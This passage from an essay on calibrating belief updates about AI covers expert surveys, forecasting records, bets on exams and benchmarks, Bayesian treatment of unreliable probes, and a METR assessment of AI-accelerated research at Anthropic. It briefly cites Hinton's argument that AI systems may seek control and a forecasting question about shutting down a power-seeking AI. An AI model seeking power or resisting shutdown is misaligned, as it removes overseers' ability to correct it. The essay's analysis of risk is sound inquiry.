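Experts who change their minds get more news coverage than those who don't, and surveys can correct for this. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again in late 2023, when 2,778 of them replied. Between the two surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability they gave to an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% both times.

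The researchers as a group therefore changed their views a lot on timing and hardly at all on danger, as one would expect if chatbots were mainly evidence about when very capable AI will arrive. But most of the people invited to take the survey didn't reply, and the answers depended heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to do every human occupation instead of every task.

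The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of people, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026. Panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

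Of the 264 people who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and 74% did neither. A journalist looking for dramatic conversions could have found about 40 people who had become much more impressed by AI, or about 29 who had become much less impressed, but would have had no reason to write about the other 195.

Frequently updated forecasts also show reversals that a single announcement can't. FutureSearch reports that the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026. It adds that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or update the ones they make, so onlookers can't track their views this way.

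### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The results of November 2026 produced a new disagreement between two experts in the same field. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all specialists believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. On 3 December, Lance Fortnow, who has studied the problem for decades, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that his beliefs had not wavered and that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

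Both men were responding to much the same news. Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. OpenAI had also shown that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows as *n* to the power 9/4, which required proving that no faster method exists. Aaronson had expected any proof of that kind to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, so this one was strong evidence for him.

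Fortnow argued that the new methods don't carry over, because adding and multiplying may be a much weaker form of computation than what ordinary computers do. For instance, a fast randomised method can check whether a circuit that only adds and multiplies always gives zero, but the comparable question about simple logic circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. In his view, setting language models to work on P versus NP is like getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon.

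An onlooker who can't follow the proofs learns from this pair that the evidence doesn't force a specialist to either conclusion. Someone who saw only Aaronson's post, which has the more striking title, would have missed that. Aaronson's record doesn't settle the matter either. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, jokes that people should listen to him more because AI had proved a conjecture he made in 2009, but that conjecture was a prediction about mathematics. He says he was wrong for years about how soon AI would become important, and that Yudkowsky was right.

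Fortnow's steadiness is also open to criticism. He writes that specialists had long considered VP ≠ VNP a major step towards results of this kind. If so, a proof of it should have made him at least slightly less confident that P ≠ NP is out of reach. His co-author on the blog, William Gasarch, admits that in October it had not occurred to him that someone might prove no faster multiplication method exists.

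### How well experts have forecast AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress and other matters related to threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

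| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Each of the four results alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four, so the combined ratio is probably much nearer to that of a single result. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology.

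Later forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes a panel, including 277 experts, that the institute surveyed in August and September 2025. Aigazine reports that the experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and 60% by 2040. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, within a year. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year a model would manage, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

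An onlooker who relies on expert forecasts of AI's abilities should therefore lean towards earlier dates. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. The same experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039, and their record suggests that this is too low.

The record is much less useful for judging danger. Longterm Wiki reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, and debate hardly brought the two groups closer. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are little reason to prefer their estimate of the risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term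 risks. The superforecasters' misses are a reason to expect very capable AI sooner than they did, but not to change their view of what it will do. The experts may also have studied AI because they were already worried about it.

### When to defer

An onlooker needs to rely on experts for only some steps of the argument. Anyone who reads the exchange about Fox News can see that ChatGPT missed the second meaning until Hinton gave it a hint. But an onlooker has to rely on specialists to know whether a proof about adding and multiplying brings P ≠ NP closer, because few people can judge that themselves.

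Relying on many experts is safer than relying on one. In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But even the median didn't clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and an onlooker can apply that rule without consulting anyone.

No group has a track record of predicting whether capable machines will lead to catastrophe, so an onlooker has to examine the experts' arguments. Hinton argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control, and a careful onlooker can assess that claim without his credentials. If the argument persuades her, she should raise her estimate of the risk, but she should not raise it again because Hinton believes it.

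## How large a well-calibrated update is

A tester who wants to change her beliefs by the right amount has to do most of the work before the machine answers, while she can't yet fit her standard to the result. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the exact question, the model and its settings.
2. Write down the pass mark, and ask someone else to apply it if possible.
3. Estimate how likely a pass is if the model has the ability and if it doesn't, and how likely it is that the question doesn't test the ability at all.
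4. Write down the credence to hold after a pass and after a failure.
5. Ask the question several times, with variants, including at least one where the usual answer is wrong.
6. Update once, on the whole record.

Step 4 helps avoid the common mistake of updating on a pass but not on a failure. The researcher in the earlier example is 20% confident that a model understands jokes, and she expects a correct explanation 90% of the time if it does and 30% if it doesn't. A pass has a 42% chance overall and should move her to 43%. If she plans to stay at 20% after a failure, her planned credences average about 30%. For them to average her current 20%, a failure has to lower her credence to about 3%.

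Step 5 can change which scores count as evidence of understanding. With ten new jokes and the same figures, seven correct explanations favour understanding by about 6 to 1, while six, which most people would still call a decent score, count against it by about 3 to 1. This arithmetic treats the jokes as ten independent pieces of evidence, which they are only if explaining jokes is a working test of understanding.

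### A probe that may not work

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with laboratory instruments. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) use probability theory to work out how much a test result supports a hypothesis when the instrument may be faulty.

To apply the idea to a probe, let *r* be the probability that the probe is valid. If it is valid, a model with understanding passes each time with probability *s*, and one without it passes with probability *g*. If it isn't valid, every model passes. After *n* passes out of *n*, the likelihood ratio is:

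[*r* × *s*^*n* + (1 − *r*)] / [*r* × *g*^*n* + (1 − *r*)]

For a single pass, this is the contamination formula with 1 − *r* in place of *c*. It also limits the effect of repeated passes. The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 1 − *r*, so the ratio can't exceed 1/(1 − *r*). If the probe is 50% likely to be valid, the limit is 2.

The table uses *r* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.3. In the last column, each pass comes from a different kind of test, and the tests' faults are independent.

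| Passes in a row | Same kind, *s* = 1 | Same kind, *s* = 0.9 | Different kinds, *s* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.66 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 44 |

Getting ten jokes right is only slightly stronger evidence than getting one right, and in the third column it is slightly weaker. A model that understands jokes but slips 10% of the time would get through ten without an error only about 35% of the time, so a perfect run begins to suggest that the jokes are too easy. Adding a second kind of test strengthens the evidence more than adding any number of jokes. The figure of 44 is unrealistic, though, because it assumes ten tests with unrelated faults, which would be hard to find.

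The limit depends on how a faulty probe behaves. If its results were coin tosses, ten passes in a row would almost prove that the probe worked, and the ratio would be about 1,000 instead of 2. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) assume that unreliable instruments give random results like this, and find that a hypothesis can sometimes gain more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau 2013) treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead, which restores the usual view that varied evidence is better.

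Jokes seem closer to Claveau's case. When the models in Zangari and Marcuzzo's study accepted ruined puns as real ones, their errors followed a pattern, so a few more puns of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. Real probes probably fall between the two assumptions. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticizes both formal models for assuming that a faulty instrument provides no relevant information, and proposes a less extreme model. Even a small departure from that assumption can matter. If models without understanding pass a faulty probe 95% of the time instead of always, and a model with understanding never fails, fifty passes in a row give a ratio of about 14.

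### Three results carried through to AI risk

The same method can turn the best-known results into changes in estimated AI risk. Suppose again that very capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some chosen date and that catastrophe would follow 10% of the time, which makes the risk 5%. Each result is evidence about whether a model has one ability. Suppose also that the model has a 60% chance of having that ability if very capable AI will arrive by the date, and a 40% chance if it won't.

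| | Joke explained, 2022 | Nonsense questions failed, 2022 | Open problem solved, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Understanding jokes | Telling sense from nonsense | Original mathematics |
| Chance that the probe works | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of this result with the ability, if the probe works | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of this result without it, if the probe works | 30% | 90% | 5% |
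| Likelihood ratio for the ability | 1.46 | 0.75 | 3.8 |

Hinton's joke gets only a 50% chance of working as a test, because ChatGPT could have relied on familiar patterns and on his hint. For Hofstadter and Bender's questions, "not working" means that GPT-3 would have failed whatever its abilities, and Cammarata's earlier prompt had already made that likely. Nobody had a solution to Knuth's problem that could have leaked, so the main doubt is how much Stappers's reminders and restarts contributed. The 50% for Knuth's problem is low because capable mathematicians often fail to solve open problems.

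For the joke, the chance of a good explanation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95 with understanding and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65 without it. The overall chance is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83 in a world where very capable AI arrives, and 0.77 in a world where it doesn't. The ratio of 0.83 to 0.77 is 1.08, which raises the chance of arrival from 50% to 51.9% and the risk from 5% to 5.19%. The same steps give the other figures in the first row below. Each later row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

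| Assumption | Joke | Nonsense questions | Open problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | +0.19 points | −0.14 | +0.58 |
| The probe certainly works | +0.50 | −0.80 | +0.82 |
| The ability is 90% likely with arrival and 10% without | +0.75 | −0.56 | +2.33 |
| Catastrophe follows arrival 50% of the time | +0.94 | −0.71 | +2.91 |
| Arrival was already 90% likely | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.19 |

The open problem moves the estimate about three times as far as the joke, mainly because a model without the ability would rarely solve it. Its effect in 2026 was probably smaller than the figure in the first row, since many people already considered very capable AI likely and had less room to raise their estimates. If the joke probe has only a 50% chance of working, no number of jokes could raise the estimated risk by more than a third of a percentage point.

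The assumed probability of catastrophe once very capable AI exists matters most for the joke and the open problem. It multiplies every change in the table, and none of the three results provides evidence about it. Two people who agree about what Claude did with Knuth's loops should therefore still update by different amounts if they assume different probabilities. For the nonsense questions, the validity of the probe matters slightly more, so retesting with a different prompt was the right response to Hofstadter's essay.

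This ranking depends on how far each assumption varies. But a range of 10% to 50% for the danger is narrow compared with how much experts disagree.

### Experts who committed in advance

In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT 31 out of 100, a D, on his latest labour economics exam. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He bet Matthew Barnett $500 that AI would still not excel at his exams by 30 January 2029. An AI of Barnett's choice gets one attempt at each of Caplan's six most recent midterms, and Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five. Caplan marks the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

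GPT-4 came out two months later. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 on the same exam, where an A required 60. He wrote that he had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, Barnett would have had about an 11% chance of winning. After the result, Caplan gave himself only a 10% to 15% chance of winning, "via luck". That shift implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 50 to 70 from one exam, far more than any of the three results above justified, even for the ability it tested.

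Such a large update was reasonable because Caplan's question was about the exam itself. He didn't have to infer understanding from the score, or danger from understanding, so the score was almost direct evidence. He suspected at first that his blog post had entered the training data. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but to rule that out he also gave GPT-4 an exam from an entirely new course. Caplan reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

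A score on one exam can depend partly on chance and on the marker's judgement. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, ran the original exam separately and gave GPT-4 a score of 66. GPT-4 correctly called a statement about credit markets true in Barnett's run but called it false in Caplan's. On a question about inflation and the minimum wage, Barnett gave it 8 marks out of 20 and Caplan gave it 17.

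Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had set OpenAI a similar challenge in mid-2022. He asked for a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level American test, without specific training on its questions. According to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, he thought passing would require critical thinking and be a clear breakthrough. He expected it to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. The model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right, and an outside expert who marked the written answers gave it the top grade.

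The biology exam was a much better probe than a joke, because Gates specified the task, what would count as a pass and the expected date beforehand, and a stranger marked the answers. But OpenAI knew which exam was coming, and biology questions and answers are common in textbooks and on websites. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. OODA Loop quotes Gates as saying the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. Nobody had set a pass mark for that question or collected the people's answers for comparison, and sympathetic advice is common online. Gates called the whole experience "stunning", but it is hard to tell how much of that reaction came from the exam and how much from the reply. He concluded that the technology was important, and the exam supports that better than it would support a conclusion about danger.

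Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, also agreed on what to conclude from the result. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, both men will count that as strong evidence that it has the generality in "artificial general intelligence". A panel of judges will decide, and a separate system for each task won't count.

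Brundage has staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. But the stakes are weaker evidence of his confidence than they appear, because both men have promised to give their stakes to charity whoever wins, and the loser loses only the choice of charity.

The bet is still open, with about thirteen months left. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Since then, AI has solved the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and produced computer-checked proofs of famous theorems, which bear on three of the ten tasks. The judges may not count the theorems as discoveries made with little human involvement, because mathematicians guided some of that work. Brundage needs AI to complete at least eight of the tasks, so if it can't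 write a Pulitzer-calibre book or an Oscar-calibre screenplay, it has to do everything else on the list.

### Events that would change people's minds

None of these commitments included a credence in catastrophe. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk and asked which events would change their credences. The worried group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most.

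Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. The two groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or roughly one percentage point. This figure is an average over the possible answers, so a particular answer could move someone further. But the participants were looking for the most informative near-term events they could think of, and a riddle typed into a chatbot is unlikely to be more informative. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208.

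In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small networks of questions in which each answer changes the probability of the next. One question, mainly about when very capable AI will arrive, is whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years between 2023 and 2030. Another, about how AI will behave, is whether anyone will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it has sought power.

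### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Better evidence about arrival came in November 2026 from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

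METR also published figures for how wrong its estimate could be. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as a 1.9-times speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Hinton's joke has no such range. Outsiders can't check everything behind METR's estimate, however, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

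In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, called the result the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She reasoned that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress also depends on computing power for training, so doubling the pace means finding better methods about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes experiments, which also need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raised this to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff reported about 12.

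How far to update depended on what people had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the report implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. By the 1/*q* bound, such a surprise could justify multiplying a credence by 25 or more. Everyone on the team now expects AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the report, the member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

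Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates because he had already expected something similar. He added that anyone who needed a major update must have made a mistake earlier. That is too strict, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen about 4% of the time. But a team surprised this badly must still consider that its model was wrong.

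The result is much stronger evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power might still slow it. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, although it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

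If METR's finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 for arrival, it raises the risk from 5% to 7.5%, an increase about 13 times as large as the change the joke produced.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Most of these inputs are guesses, and anyone could choose others to get the answer they want. They can still help show what someone would have to believe to justify a large update. Suppose the joke certainly tests understanding, a model without understanding would explain it only 5% of the time, and understanding is 90% likely with arrival and 10% likely without it. The joke then raises the risk from 5% to about 8.6%. Anyone who raised their estimate further because of the joke would have to defend even more extreme assumptions, or explain why the joke changed their view of the danger itself.

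Testers can also replace some guesses with measurements. To estimate how often a model without understanding would pass, a tester can give the same joke to older and smaller models that plainly lack understanding. If 6 of 20 pass, 30% is a reasonable figure for *g*. Ruined versions of the joke help to estimate *r*. Nobody can measure the later steps this way, but people can commit to figures and learn from the results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a person. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Within weeks a model reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March she judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was itself rough, with an interval from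 5.3 to 66 hours. But because she had written down percentiles, readers could see how far off she thought she was.

### A hypothesis nobody had considered

Bayes' rule divides credence among hypotheses that someone has already thought of. A surprising answer may be valuable because it suggests a new hypothesis, such as that a network trained to predict text might have to build a model of the world. A likelihood ratio written down beforehand could not account for that new hypothesis.

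Part of the remedy is to reserve some credence for "none of the above". Suppose a tester gives this option 5%, and thinks a certain answer would be 30% likely if it were true but only 2% likely under the hypotheses on her list. If she gets that answer, her credence in "none of the above" should rise from 5% to about 44%. She still won't know what the missing hypothesis is, but her list may well be incomplete, and looking for another explanation is worth the time.

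Lifland and colleagues did this after METR's report. They tried to explain why their model had been so far off, considering different input values and changes to its structure, but could not reach strong conclusions. They still had to issue a forecast, so they compared several simpler models and kept the original, using only the scenarios that matched METR's figures.

A hypothesis invented to explain a model's answer needs new evidence, because its inventor can always make that answer look likely. The original answer therefore can't count at full strength as evidence for it. If GPT-4's comparison of a compost heap with an atom bomb persuades a researcher that models find deep analogies, she should choose pairs of things that nobody has compared in print and write down what a good answer would have to contain before asking GPT-4 to compare them.
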